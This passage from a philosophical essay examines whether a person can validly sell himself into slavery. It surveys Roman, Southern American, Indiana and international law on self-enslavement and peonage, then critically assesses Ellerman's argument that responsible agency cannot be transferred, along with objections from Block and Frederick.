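Kinsella could also drop the claim that the victim owns the robber. A court can imprison a robber for five years without making him anyone's property. His jailer may not sell him, take him home as a servant, or keep him after the sentence ends. This answers Block's complaint that libertarians would let a murderer become a slave but not the sick child's father, because on this view punishment makes nobody a slave.

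## How law has treated self-sale and lifelong service

Philosophers mostly discuss self-sale through invented cases, but several legal systems have had to decide real ones. Their decisions show who agreed to such arrangements, why, and what happened when someone wanted to leave. They cannot settle whether a person has the power to sell himself, since a law can be unjust.

### Roman law and other early codes

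Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law, gives three ways of becoming a slave. In one, a free person over twenty lets himself be sold so that he can share the price. Ellerman reads this as slavery by explicit contract. Scholars of Roman law usually read it as a penalty for fraud, an interpretation W. W. Buckland set out in *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908).

Roman jurists held that a private agreement could not make anyone a slave, which made a kind of fraud possible. Titus, a free man, could have his friend Gaius sell him as a slave to a stranger who could not easily tell that he was free. The friends would split the money, and Titus would then prove his free birth in court, leaving the buyer with neither the slave nor his money. To prevent this, the law refused to hear Titus's claim to freedom if he was over twenty and had taken a share of the price.

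The rule protected only a buyer who did not know that Titus was free. If the stranger knew, Titus could still claim his freedom. B knew that A was free when she paid him $200,000, so on this reading a Roman court would have let A claim his freedom.

Some free Romans may still have used the rule to sell themselves in earnest. The French historians Jacques Ramin and Paul Veyne argued in 1981 that voluntary slavery was a real practice in Rome. A buyer who wanted to keep such a man could claim not to have known he was free. But if the parties had to hide their agreement to make it work, Roman law did not openly accept it as a contract.

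Ellerman also finds writers who treated the other two routes into slavery, capture in war and birth to a slave mother, as contracts. Thomas Hobbes wrote that a defeated man becomes a servant by promising to obey the victor in return for his life. Samuel von Pufendorf, a German jurist, thought that a slave's child owed a lifetime of work for the food he ate before he was old enough to be useful. An infant cannot agree to such an exchange, but these readings show how much later writers wanted consent to justify slavery.

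Other codes accepted self-sale more plainly. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024) reports that under a fourteenth-century body of Scottish law, a free man could give up his liberty in court but could not recover it in his lifetime. In early modern Russia, most people in bondage had entered it by contract, for a limited time or until the master died. In part of south-western India in the early nineteenth century, some men bound themselves to lifelong service to pay for their weddings. Their masters could mortgage their services but not sell them.

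The article argues that eighteenth-century abolitionists made coercion part of the meaning of "slavery," and that people then gave less attention to the exploitation of those who had agreed to serve. If that is right, Rothbard's claim that voluntary slavery is a contradiction relies partly on a fairly recent use of the word. Changing the word would not settle whether A can leave.

### Voluntary enslavement in the American South

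Shortly before the American Civil War, several Southern states passed laws that let free Black people become slaves. West (2020), in *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests*, counts seven states that passed general laws of this kind between 1856 and the war: Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. Louisiana's act of 1859 allowed free people of colour to choose masters and become slaves for life. South Carolina and Georgia approved individual requests by special acts.

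The Virginia General Assembly's *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes* (1856) allowed a man of at least twenty-one or a woman of at least eighteen to ask a court for permission to become the slave of a particular person. Two witnesses had to sign the petition, and the clerk posted a notice on the courthouse door for a month. The court then questioned the petitioner and the proposed master separately, with a state attorney present, and could grant the request only if it found no fraud or collusion and no other good reason to refuse.

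If the court agreed, it estimated what the petitioner would be worth as a slave. The master paid half that sum into court, and the clerk passed it on to the state treasury after taking a commission. The master also gave a bond to ensure that the new slave would never need public support. From then on, the petitioner had the same legal position as someone born a slave, though a woman's existing children stayed free. The act did not provide for paying the petitioner. The title of the Virginia General Assembly's 1861 *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes, without compensation to the Commonwealth* indicates that the state dropped its charge that year.

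Virginia sold the petitioner at half price and kept the money, so these were not self-sale contracts like A's. Any benefit to the petitioner had to come from something else, usually being allowed to stay near their family.

North Carolina's legislature considered individual requests for enslavement. An 1858 bill would have allowed Emily Hooper, a Black citizen of Liberia, to return to slavery under her former owner, Sally Mallett of Chapel Hill. Legislators described such bills as favours. Newspaper notices collected by Fourth Generation Inclusive, a website on North Carolina's free people of colour, include an 1860 bill "for the relief of" Sythia Chavis that would have let her sell herself into slavery.

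The state's other laws explain why someone in Hooper's position might have needed such relief. According to Taylor's *The Free Negro in North Carolina* (electronic edition, 2002), an 1830 law required most newly freed slaves to leave the state within ninety days and never return. Another law barred free Black residents from returning after ninety days or more away. The legislature could have let Hooper come home as a free woman, but the bill provided only for her return to slavery.

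### How many people petitioned, and why

Few free Black people used these laws. West found 143 enslavement petitions across the South, roughly one for every 1,750 of the about 250,000 free Black people who lived there in 1860. Maris-Wolf (2011), in *Liberty, Bondage, and the Pursuit of Happiness*, used Virginia's county records and found more than 110 people there who proposed to enslave themselves between 1854 and 1864, some with their children. The two counts use different records and probably overlap, but even their sum would be only about one in a thousand of the South's free Black population.

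Most of the petitioners West studied wanted to stay in their homes with their families. A Virginia law of 1806 required freed slaves to leave the state within twelve months unless they got permission to remain. Officials enforced the law only sporadically, but someone with an enslaved wife or child could not safely ignore it. According to *Petitions for Re-enslavement*, which describes a collection of Virginia court records, many emancipated people also lacked the money to move to a free state.

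Jeptha, Thaddeus and Timothy Chapman became free under their late owner's will when Timothy, the youngest, turned twenty-one on Christmas Day 1857. In a petition described by The UncommonWealth, a blog of the Library of Virginia, they asked to give up their freedom, writing that they had stayed in the state as long as the law permitted.

Walker Fitch, a labourer from Augusta County, Virginia, petitioned in 1861 to become the slave of Michael Harman, for whom he had worked for several years. The petition, which is entirely in Harman's handwriting, describes Fitch as "weary of freedom". West suspects that Harman wanted to acquire a young labourer for nothing. But she also thinks Fitch may have had good reasons of his own, since Harman owned his wife and children, and as Harman's slave he could have lived with them while doing much the same work as before. Nobody recorded whether the petition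 was granted.

Arkansas put much more pressure on people to choose slavery. An act of 1859 ordered every free Black person to leave the state by the start of 1860 or choose a master. It applied to roughly 700 people, most of whom fled. Robert Deam, aged fifty-five, stayed, and the sheriff of Pulaski County caught him. Deam "selected" Thomas Yell, whose family he had been living with ten years earlier, and Yell paid the county half of Deam's $250 valuation. A defender of the law at the time, quoted in *Choosing To Become a Slave* (2011), blamed Northern abolitionists for making it necessary and wrote that they had "forced into voluntary slavery" many free Black people.

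Historians disagree about how much protection Virginia's procedure gave. Many have read the 1856 act as a step towards enslaving the state's whole free Black population. Maris-Wolf disagrees. He argues that the act's safeguards stopped both the state and individual slaveholders from coercing people into slavery, and that, if anything, the state tried to prevent self-enslavement.

The safeguards may well have stopped a master from threatening someone into signing. A judge who questioned Fitch alone could ask whether Harman had pressured him. But the judge could not free Fitch's wife or repeal the law of 1806. Maris-Wolf himself says the threat of removal could make slavery with one's family seem preferable to freedom without them. The procedure could therefore establish that a petitioner understood his choice and had made it himself, even though the state had removed the option he would have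 preferred.

*To Live and Die in the Land of their Nativity*, a study of residency petitions, describes many free Black Virginians who asked to stay in the state without giving up their freedom. One, a chair maker named Starke, described himself as honest and useful to society. Others got white neighbours to sign in their support. Their petitions suggest that people who instead asked to be enslaved did so mostly to stay where they were.

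Nozick's own standard counts against treating most of these petitions as voluntary, because those who limited the petitioners' options did not act within their rights. Virginia had no right to banish people because of their colour, and Harman had no right to own Fitch's wife. The statutes are not a clear example of a free market in lifelong labour, though Philmore cited them as precedents for one. The petitions are also not good evidence that any petitioner was one of Frederick's natural slaves, since Harman wrote the words about being weary of freedom.

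This does not show that nobody could consent to slavery. A was under no such pressure when he signed, and the Southern petitions do not settle whether his consent could bind him. A court could decide that only in a case where someone had agreed to serve and then changed her mind.

### Mary Clark's indenture

The Supreme Court of Indiana decided such a case in 1821. Mary Clark, a Black woman in Vincennes, had signed an indenture in 1816 to serve G. W. Johnston as a housemaid for twenty years. Five years later she asked a court to release her. Indiana's constitution of 1816 banned slavery and involuntary servitude, but Johnston argued that she had agreed to serve him. The local court sided with him, and she appealed.

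The Supreme Court freed Clark. It reasoned that even if she had agreed to the indenture in 1816, her request to leave showed that her service was now involuntary, and the indenture could not override the constitution's ban on holding her against her present will. Clark had come to Indiana as a slave, which might raise doubts about how freely she had signed, but the court did not rely on that.

The court would not order Clark to perform the contract because a servant has to work under her master's eye, perhaps for years, and it considered forcing her to do so as degrading as slavery. It treated apprentices, soldiers and sailors as special cases. Its reasoning still left room for a master to claim money from a servant who broke her contract.

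Clark's case counters Block's claim that force can be voluntary because the slave agreed to it earlier. The court looked at what she wanted when she asked to leave. But the court was applying a constitution that already banned involuntary servitude, so it did not have to show that the ban was just.

### The Thirteenth Amendment and peonage

The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) banned slavery and involuntary servitude throughout the United States, "except as a punishment for crime." The exception covers people who forfeit their liberty by committing a crime. The amendment does not define "involuntary," which can mean that a worker never agreed to serve or that he no longer wants to.

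Congress banned peonage, a system in which a debtor had to work for his creditor until he had paid off the debt, in the Peonage Act of 1867. Peonage was common in New Mexico, which the United States had taken from Mexico. The act covered "voluntary or involuntary" service of this kind, and Ellerman cites the legal scholar Aviam Soifer, who says it abolished voluntary as well as involuntary servitude.

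In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the federal ban on peonage does not prevent a debtor from agreeing to work off his debt, as long as he can stop at any time and face only a claim for damages. The arrangement becomes peonage when law or force compels him to continue. Under this rule, Philmore's seller may work to repay his buyer, but the buyer cannot make him stay.

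The Court had taken a different view of sailors eight years earlier. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), several seamen had signed on for a voyage and left their ship, the *Arago*, in Oregon. Officials arrested them and forced them back aboard. The majority held that this did not violate the Thirteenth Amendment, partly because service that someone knowingly agrees to is not involuntary, and partly because the law had long treated sailors differently. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that private service becomes involuntary servitude as soon as someone is forced to continue it. In 1915 Congress ended imprisonment for desertion for American seamen.

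### *Bailey v. Alabama*

Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, agreed in December 1907 to work for an Alabama company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which he was to repay from his wages at $1.25 a month. He worked through January and left in early February without repaying the rest.

Under Alabama law, a worker committed a crime if he signed such a contract intending to defraud his employer and took an advance. Prosecutors had found that intention hard to prove, so in 1903 the legislature allowed juries to infer it solely from a worker's leaving without repaying the money. Alabama's rules of evidence also prevented the accused from testifying about what he had privately intended. A jury convicted Bailey, and the court fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

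The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Bailey's conviction in 1911. Justice Hughes wrote that a state may punish real fraud, but that this statute in effect punished workers for leaving while in debt. The threat of prison would keep them at work as surely as an order to perform the contract. Alabama had therefore created a form of peonage, which the Peonage Act and the Thirteenth Amendment forbade. Hughes said the decision did not depend on Bailey's race.

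The Alabama statute resembles Block's argument that the sick child's father becomes a thief by taking the money and leaving. Both treat a broken promise as a crime and then use the crime to justify force. Hughes did not dispute that Bailey might owe the company money, but he held that Alabama could not make him work by presuming that anyone who failed to pay had committed fraud.

Justice Holmes dissented. He argued that if Bailey's contract was lawful, breaking it was wrong, and a criminal penalty merely gave Bailey a stronger reason to do what he ought to do. The law already put some pressure on him by making him liable for damages, and nobody thought this made him a slave.

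Holmes was right that damages also put pressure on workers, but someone who owes damages can still leave and pay over time. Bailey could avoid the criminal penalty only by finding the money or by staying with an employer he wanted to leave. This difference matters more as the contract gets longer.

Block could still say that the majority got the ethics wrong. But the history weakens Vandenberg and Block's warning that no contract will be safe if sellers are allowed to change their minds. American courts have long refused to make ordinary workers serve out their contracts, yet employers still hire people, pay advances and sue for breach.

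### Consent under international law

The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of an owner. The definition does not mention force or consent, so a person whom someone else can sell or lock up at will falls within it even if he signed a contract agreeing to this. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* therefore overstates the convention's position when it describes the convention as treating slavery as a kind of forced labour. The convention mentions forced labour separately, when it requires states to keep it from developing into conditions like slavery.

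The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that someone exacts under threat of a penalty and for which the worker has not offered himself voluntarily. A person who agrees to lifelong service has offered himself by signing the contract. But the organisation's committee of experts has said that a law turns agreed work into compulsory service if it prevents workers from leaving long-term jobs with reasonable notice, which implies that the worker's consent must last as long as the work.

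A 1956 United Nations convention bans some arrangements even when people agree to them. One is serfdom, in which a tenant must live and work on someone else's land and cannot change his status. Another is debt bondage, in which a debtor pledges his services but their reasonable value does not go towards the debt, or the work has no time limit.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) bans servitude without qualification. A proposal during the drafting would have banned only "involuntary" servitude. According to the UN's 1955 commentary on the draft, opponents replied that nobody should be able to contract himself into bondage, and the final text leaves the word out. This is the closest international law comes to deciding A's case directly.

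Under the UN's trafficking protocol (2000), an adult victim's consent to exploitation is irrelevant only if the trafficker used an improper means, such as force, fraud or abuse of a position of vulnerability. Trafficking in adults requires such a means, an act such as recruiting or harbouring someone, and the purpose of exploiting them. If the victim is under eighteen, the act and the purpose are enough.

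B probably did not traffic A, because she used no force or fraud and he was not in need. The father of the sick child is a harder case. Vandenberg and Block would call the rich man a benefactor, but he took advantage of the child's illness, and a court might call this abuse of a position of vulnerability.

The European Court of Human Rights similarly held in *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017) that a worker's earlier consent does not rule out forced labour when an employer exploits his vulnerability. The workers, migrants from Bangladesh, had agreed to pick strawberries on a Greek farm, where armed guards watched them and their employers withheld their wages.

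Some national laws go beyond making the contract unenforceable. Under the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which applies in England and Wales, a person's consent does not prevent a court from finding that he was held in slavery or servitude. B could therefore commit a crime by controlling A as an owner would, even while he was content to obey her. Libertarians who, like Barnett, only want courts to let A leave would have reason to object if B were convicted before A asked to go.

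## Ellerman's argument that responsible agency cannot be transferred

The Supreme Court of Indiana freed Mary Clark because she no longer wanted to serve. On Ellerman's argument, her indenture would have been invalid from the day she signed it, even if she had been glad to stay for all twenty years. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that people can consent to slavery freely and knowingly, but he objects that the contract depends on a transfer of responsible agency, which nobody can make.

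The argument starts from a difference between people and tools. Suppose A lends his neighbour a shovel, and the neighbour digs through a gas pipe. The neighbour decided where to dig, so he is responsible for the damage and A is not. Now suppose A hires himself out to the neighbour, who tells him to dig in the same place. A knows about the pipe and digs anyway. A shares responsibility for the damage, because he decided to follow the instruction and dug the hole. Ellerman stresses that this is a point about what A can do, not what he ought to do.

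A person has de facto responsibility for a result if his deliberate action brought it about, regardless of the law. Legal imputation is the law's assignment of a result, with its debts and gains, to a particular person or company. The law usually assigns a result to the person who is de facto responsible for it, as when a court makes a vandal pay for the window he broke. If the court made his brother pay instead, it would be assigning the result to someone who was not de facto responsible.

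With these terms, the argument against self-sale has five steps:

1. The contract gives an adult the legal role of a thing, or of a dependant such as a child.
2. His consent does not make him one, because he still decides what to do and does it.
3. The law counts his obedience as if he had really transferred himself.
4. The law then imputes the results of his actions to someone else.
5. The contract therefore rests on a fiction and is invalid.

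Suppose A became B's slave under the law of the old American South, and B made A weave carpets. For most purposes, the law would treat A as part of B's equipment. A would choose the wool and work the loom, but B would own every carpet. If A damaged a customer's floor while delivering one, the customer would have to seek compensation from B, because A could own nothing to pay with.

Some people lack responsible agency. Ellerman, in *Abolish Human Rentals*, gives infants and the insane as examples. The law can put them in someone else's care without any fiction, because their legal role matches the facts. A healthy adult still has responsible agency after signing a contract, regardless of how long the contract lasts or how much it pays. This is why Ellerman thinks the argument also rules out ordinary employment.

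### The hired criminal

Suppose B hires a van and a driver to help her rob a jeweller's shop, and the driver knows the plan. When the police catch them, the van goes back to the rental firm and the driver goes to prison with B. He cannot defend himself by saying that she had hired him for the day and made all the decisions. According to a textbook on the law of master and servant that Ellerman quotes, both are guilty because they carried out the crime together, even though one employed the other.

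The following week, another customer hires a van and driver to deliver flowers. This driver also watches the traffic, reads the map and keeps deciding to follow instructions. If being hired did not make the first driver a tool like the van, it does not make the second driver one just because his work is lawful.

Slave law depended on a similar switch. Before the Civil War, an Alabama court said that slaves were rational beings who counted as persons when they committed crimes but were "things, not persons" in civil matters. The abolitionist William Goodell complained that the law treated a slave as a person only when someone wanted to punish him. Ellerman thinks the fiction that a slave is a thing becomes plain when the slave commits a crime.

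The example establishes the second step of the argument but gives less support to the fourth. The getaway driver is guilty because he knowingly took part in a robbery. If B had told him she was collecting an order from the jeweller, he would have driven the same route just as deliberately and committed no crime. Criminal guilt therefore depends on what a person knew and intended, as well as on whether he acted.

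When work is lawful, the parties have only money to divide, and people can often settle by agreement who gets money, though not who is guilty. Two friends who bake cakes together may agree that one will take a fixed fee and the other will keep the profits, but if they deliberately poison a customer, no agreement between them can make only one of them to blame. The law can treat these agreements differently without pretending that either friend is a tool rather than a responsible person.

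The comparison with a hired criminal also fits some slaves better than others. The driver joined the robbery willingly, but if A wants to leave and obeys only because B will whip him, he is more like a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint. Courts generally excuse the clerk and blame the robber. Ellerman allows for this when he says that nobody can bypass another person's judgement "short of coercion." The clerk is still a person, since only people can be excused. But the more B threatens A, the less responsible A is for what he does on her orders. Ellerman's argument is therefore clearest for a contented slave, whereas the Indiana court's reasoning only helps one who wants to leave.

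### Coverture marriage

Ellerman applies the same argument to coverture, the form of marriage under English and American common law that made a wife legally dependent on her husband. Blackstone wrote that marriage made husband and wife one person in law and suspended the wife's legal existence or merged it into her husband's. She could own property and make contracts only in his name.

Suppose Harriet runs a bakery. Before she marries, she can sign a lease, sue a miller who sends her bad flour, and keep what she earns. After she marries, she bakes the same bread, but the law gives her the role of a dependant. Consenting to the marriage has not made her any worse at judging flour or reading a lease. The law still treats her obedience as if her legal personality had passed to her husband, and it assigns him the bakery's earnings and debts. By Ellerman's reasoning, the marriage contract rested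 on a fiction, even if she agreed to it happily.

William Thompson, an early campaigner for women's rights, made much the same point in 1825. In a passage Ellerman quotes, Thompson observes that the law treated an unmarried adult woman as capable of governing herself, then treated her as a child again as soon as she married. He asks what "mysterious circumstance" in marriage could change her so completely. A court may appoint a guardian for a man with dementia because he can no longer manage his affairs, but Harriet was as able to manage hers after her wedding as before it.

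Ellerman also imagines a modern version of coverture that does not discriminate by sex. Any adult could become the "dependent" of another adult, who would hold all the dependent's property and make contracts in his or her own name. A husband could become his wife's dependent, or one brother the other's. Someone who objects to coverture only because it put women under men would have no objection to this contract, so anyone who still finds it wrong has a reason to think that consent and equal treatment are not enough to justify it.

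Coverture fits the argument well because the law stated the fiction openly. English law even applied it in some criminal cases. Until 1925, courts presumed that a wife who committed certain crimes in her husband's presence had acted under his coercion. Slave law, by contrast, dropped the fiction when a slave committed a crime. Coverture was therefore more consistent, but no more acceptable. The inconsistency in slave law is useful evidence that slaves were persons, but removing it would not have made slavery any better.

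The abolition of coverture does not show that legislators accepted Ellerman's argument. Ellerman says it is safe to speculate that an inalienable-rights argument lies behind a state's decision to abolish a contract instead of regulating it. But states also abolish contracts for other reasons, and many ban the sale of ivory to protect elephants. Reformers had practical reasons to end coverture too, since a husband could spend his wife's wages on drink. Those reasons could have been enough even if nobody had thought about legal fictions.

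### From belief to action

Ellerman traces the argument to the Protestant Reformation. In 1523 Martin Luther wrote that rulers who try to compel belief can make people obey only in word and deed. He argued that nobody can believe for someone else, just as nobody can go to heaven for someone else. In 1670 the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza applied the idea to politics, arguing that a person cannot give up his right to reason and judge for himself, even by consent. Spinoza admitted that someone might depend so heavily on another man's words that he was in effect ruled by him, but he thought that each person's understanding was still his own.

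Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, turned this into a general test in *A System of Moral Philosophy* (1755). A right is alienable only if a transfer of it "can be made effectually" and may serve some interest of individuals or society. If it fails either condition, it is inalienable. The right to a shovel passes the test. The right of private judgement fails both conditions, because a person cannot change his opinions to suit someone else, and making him pretend does no good. Ellerman relies on the first condition. (Hutcheson himself classed the right to one's labour as alienable, which is awkward for Ellerman's attack on employment.)

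In *Neo-abolitionism*, a talk he gave in Munich, Ellerman (2017) argues that people cannot hand over the decision about what to do, just as they cannot hand over the decision about what to believe. A Catholic who believes whatever the Pope teaches has decided to trust the Pope. Likewise, if B tells A to scrub the floor and A does it, A has decided to scrub the floor.

This is right about who decides, but payment works differently on belief and action. Nobody can make himself believe that the moon is made of cheese because someone offers him $200,000, but plenty of people would scrub a floor for much less. Luther's ruler fails because he wants faith and gets only outward conformity, whereas outward conformity is enough for B, who wants a clean floor.

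The result of Hutcheson's test therefore depends on what A is supposed to have transferred. A cannot effectually transfer his judgement, but he may be able to transfer the right to tell him what to do. A defender of slavery contracts can say that B paid only for that right.

### Whether the contract transfers agency at all

Frederick makes this objection in a post on Oxford University Press's blog. He imagines that Guy agrees to act as Doll directs and lets her use force or punishment if he does not, though she may not order him to violate anyone else's rights. According to Frederick, Guy gave Doll his right to direct his actions, and so took on a duty to obey her, but he never tried to give her his power to control them. Guy still has free will, which he sometimes uses to disobey because he enjoys the punishment, and he still deserves praise or blame for what he does.

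If Frederick is right, the first step of Ellerman's argument fails, because the contract does not give Guy the role of a thing. Frederick accepts that slaves resemble things in that both can have owners, but he denies that this makes slaves things. He says that only a person can be a slave. In *A liberal argument for slavery*, Kershnar similarly denies that it is logically impossible for an offender to do what a slavery contract requires.

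Ellerman replies that a contract's wording does not settle what legal role it creates. The contract may never call anyone a thing, but the question is how the law treats A once he has supplied obedience, which is all he can supply. Southern law gave slaves a duty to obey and also stopped them from owning property, making contracts and suing, as if they were incapable of doing so. Ellerman's reply is convincing against slavery of that kind.

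The first step is less convincing against milder contracts. If Guy could still sue Doll for breaking their agreement and had to answer in court for any harm he did, the law would be treating him as a person with a very burdensome duty. Philmore's milder contract treats the seller this way. Whether the first step is true therefore depends on the contract's terms, and a careful drafter could leave out those that make the slave resemble a thing.

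Frederick also cites prisoners, who do not have the full right to direct their own actions. Like the jailed robber in Kinsella's reply to Rothbard, they can lose that right without losing the ability. A defender of Ellerman could answer that a prisoner forfeited his liberty by committing a crime and a person with dementia has lost the ability to govern himself, while A has neither committed a crime nor lost that ability. But this reply depends on a different principle, that only wrongdoing or incapacity can put one adult under another's control. Block would say that consent can too. The dispute would then be about whether he is right, and the fact that A remains a responsible adult would not settle it.

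Ellerman illustrates the mismatch with a story about a libertarian who envies his neighbour's dogs. He signs a contract to be the neighbour's dog in return for several walks a day and a good piece of meat for dinner. He sleeps in the doghouse, and nobody interferes. Then the neighbour tires of the arrangement and decides to have the libertarian put down. Ellerman thinks this would obviously be murder.

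Most people would agree that the killing is murder, though Block might not, because he would let a master kill his slave if the contract allowed it. But Frederick can also call it murder, since he can say the contract gave the neighbour a right to command the man but not to kill him. The story is a good objection to the view that a contract can turn a man into a dog, but Frederick's defence of slavery does not require that view.

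### Whether the fiction makes the contract invalid

Ellerman holds that a contract is automatically void if it gives a person the legal status of a non-person. But the fact that the signer is still a person does not by itself determine which contracts courts should enforce, so some further principle has to connect the two.

The argument may rest on the ordinary rule about impossible contracts. If a farmer sells a particular horse and neither side knows that it died that morning, English law treats the sale as void because there is no living horse to hand over. A contract that required A to stop being the person who performs his own actions would fail for a similar reason. This version of the argument needs no moral premise about slavery. But A promised to obey B, and this was possible, because he did it for three years before he wanted to leave.

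The law uses many fictions without doing any harm, which counts against another possibility, that the law should never rest on a fiction. When a couple adopt a girl, the law may treat her as if she had been born to them, although no court can change who gave birth to her. A company can own a warehouse and sue the tenant, as if it were a person. Ellerman calls the slavery contract a "fraud on an institutional scale," but neither A nor B is deceived, since both know that the slave is a man.

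The adopted girl gains a family from the fiction about her, whereas A loses his freedom. To explain why only the second fiction is objectionable, Ellerman needs a moral premise, for example that the law must treat people who can decide and answer for themselves as able to do so. That premise is plausible and explains what was wrong with Harriet's position as a wife, but it is a claim about how the law should treat people. Ellerman says his argument is based on the facts of human nature, "not just on moral assertion," which perhaps leaves room for such a premise, but his argument needs one.

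In a science-fiction example, Ellerman imagines a small computer in a person's brain that lets someone else take over his body at the flip of a switch. While the computer is on, the person cannot stop or influence what his body does, and he regains control when it goes off. Ellerman thinks this person would really become a thing for part of the time. He contrasts this with an ordinary contract, under which an employee or slave goes on making decisions.

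The example creates two problems. If someone could agree to have the implant, he could make himself a thing part of the time, at least with a surgeon's help. Whether this is impossible would then depend on the state of technology, much as Block argues when he uses the example of a lobotomy in reply to Rothbard. The larger problem is that a contract to rent out such a body would involve no mismatch, because while the switch was on, the law would treat the person as a thing and for practical purposes he would be one. The objection from mismatch would therefore not apply in the case that would alarm most people most.

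Ellerman can still condemn the contract because he endorses Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. He says the implant would rob the person of his personhood for a time. That is a good reason to object, but it comes from the value of being a person, and it would apply even if the law described the situation accurately.

### When one person answers for another's acts

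In the fourth step, Ellerman objects to imputing A's actions to B, but courts often hold one person liable for what another did. *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1988) defines vicarious liability as liability the law places on one party for a wrong committed by another. The most familiar kind is an employer's liability for wrongs committed by employees. If a florist's driver carelessly runs over a cyclist while making a delivery, the cyclist can claim damages from the florist, even though the florist was in her shop at the time.

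Geistfeld (2024) explains that an employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. Courts judge that scope partly by the type of work and partly by the employee's motive. The florist would probably not have to pay if her driver stopped on his round to punch a man who owed him money.

Luskin (2020), in *Caring About Corporate “Due Care”*, writes that an American company may be guilty of an employee's crime even if it had expressly forbidden the conduct and the employee took great trouble to hide it. Evidence of a thorough programme to prevent such crimes does not help the company avoid liability.

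Lumen Learning, a publisher of open course materials, describes one modern justification for employers' liability, the "deep pocket" theory. It holds that the employer should pay because it has more money, which has little to do with who caused the harm. A company or its insurer can usually cover a million-dollar accident, while the employee who caused it usually cannot.

These rules conflict with the principle of imputation, which Ellerman (2021) describes in *Neo-Abolitionism* as a standard legal principle that legal responsibility should follow factual responsibility. The florist did not run over the cyclist, but she has to pay. If the law can depart from the principle to help an injured cyclist, a defender of self-sale may ask why it cannot also depart from it to enforce an agreement between A and B.

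One answer is that employers' liability adds someone who must pay without releasing the person who did the harm. A casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, says that an injured person might prefer to sue the company "instead (or as well)." The careless driver is still liable even if the cyclist does not sue him, and the florist is liable only if the driver did something wrong.

The same is true in criminal law, where a company is liable only if an employee is, as *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) explains. The article argues that this condition makes the law too narrow, because it misses cases where people would naturally blame an organisation but not any individual in it. But the condition supports Ellerman's second step, because it makes the company's guilt depend on the guilt of a human being, and a tool such as a van cannot be guilty.

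This answer only partly rescues the principle of imputation. The florist still pays for an accident she did not cause, so the law may impute results to people who did not bring them about. These cases better fit a narrower principle, that the law may have good reasons to hold someone else responsible for a person's actions as well, but that the person's agreement to be another's instrument is not enough reason to treat him as if he had not acted. Employers' liability does not violate this principle, because the florist's driver remains legally responsible for the accident. Coverture did violate it, because it made Harriet's husband the owner of a business that she ran.

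### The hit man and his boss

Block argues that people can sell even their responsibility. He imagines a hit man who sells his to a mob boss, who agrees to take the punishment if the police catch the hit man. Block sees no contradiction in this and would let the law enforce the boss's promise. Under his rule about what criminals owe, if the boss offers to pay the penalty, the victim may not insist that the hit man pay it himself.

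A murder victim cannot collect anything, so Block imagines a machine that can move life from a living person into a dead one. Suppose the hit man is 25 and could give his victim another 55 years, while the boss is 75 and could give only 5. The victim can then object to the substitution, so the sale of responsibility fails. Block says the sale could succeed if their ages were reversed.

Two of Block's footnotes weaken the example. In one, he says he means legal responsibility, not moral responsibility. He therefore does not claim that the boss becomes the killer, which is the transfer Ellerman says is impossible. In the other, he says that if the boss runs away, the hit man must bear the penalty himself and will have failed to sell his responsibility.

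But if the hit man has to pay when the boss disappears, he seems never to have sold his responsibility. Someone who sells a car and registers the sale does not become liable for the buyer's parking fines when the buyer leaves the country. The hit man's arrangement is more like insurance, as Block himself says. An insured motorist has a promise that the insurer will pay, but he is still liable to a pedestrian he injures, so he owes the money if the insurer goes bankrupt.

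The machine makes the sale look more complete by turning murder into a debt. Anyone can settle a debt, but that does not change who incurred it. Even if the boss gave up all his remaining years, the hit man would still have pulled the trigger. The victim's family might reasonably want the hit man off the streets, and the boss giving up his years would not achieve that. Ellerman remarks that hired criminals would benefit greatly if people really could transfer their responsible agency.

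Block's better reply is that a slavery contract need not transfer responsibility. As in his answer to Rothbard, he says the main issue is whether the master may use force on the slave's body, and that guilt and responsibility are secondary.

This reply exposes the main gap in Ellerman's argument, which is that being responsible for one's acts does not guarantee a right to quit. Suppose A keeps his legal responsibility, his property and his right to sue. He will go to prison if he commits a robbery on B's orders, and he can testify against her, but none of this shows that he has a right to leave her house. Similarly, a soldier is responsible for shooting prisoners even if an officer ordered it, yet the army may arrest him for desertion.

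Ellerman says that a person who signs a slavery contract keeps whatever rights he has as a person, because he is still a person. This would protect him if the right to leave is one of those rights. But Block thinks a person can sell that right and still be a person, so Ellerman needs a separate reason to include it.

A's responsibility for his actions does support some freedom to refuse B's orders. He needs protection if he refuses to load stolen tools into her van, and also if he refuses an order that is dangerous but not obviously criminal. Suppose B tells him to drive the van with worn brakes. He may have to answer for any injuries he causes, so it would be unfair if she could punish him for refusing. Because many ordinary tasks can hurt someone, A would need a fairly wide right to refuse.

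But if B tells A to scrub a floor, A is unlikely to hurt anyone by doing it, and being responsible for a clean floor gives him no special reason to refuse. To show that A may stop and leave, one has to argue that B needs A's continuing consent, as the court held in Clark's case, and the fact that A is the one scrubbing does not prove that B needs it.

### The version that survives

Ellerman is right that A cannot transfer his responsible agency to B by signing a contract. A contract that requires such a transfer is therefore invalid, and this point helps explain what was false in coverture and Southern slave law. But it does not show that every slavery contract is invalid, because B can agree that A remains a responsible person and say that she bought only a right to his obedience.

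The weaker claim, that the law should impute results to the people who cause them, is more useful once it allows for employers' liability. It gives courts a reason to reject any contract under which A could no longer own property, bring a lawsuit or answer for his actions. It has less force against Frederick's fixed-term contract, because Guy remains responsible for what he does. By itself, it also does not rule out letting B use force to keep A while requiring her to treat him as a person in other ways.

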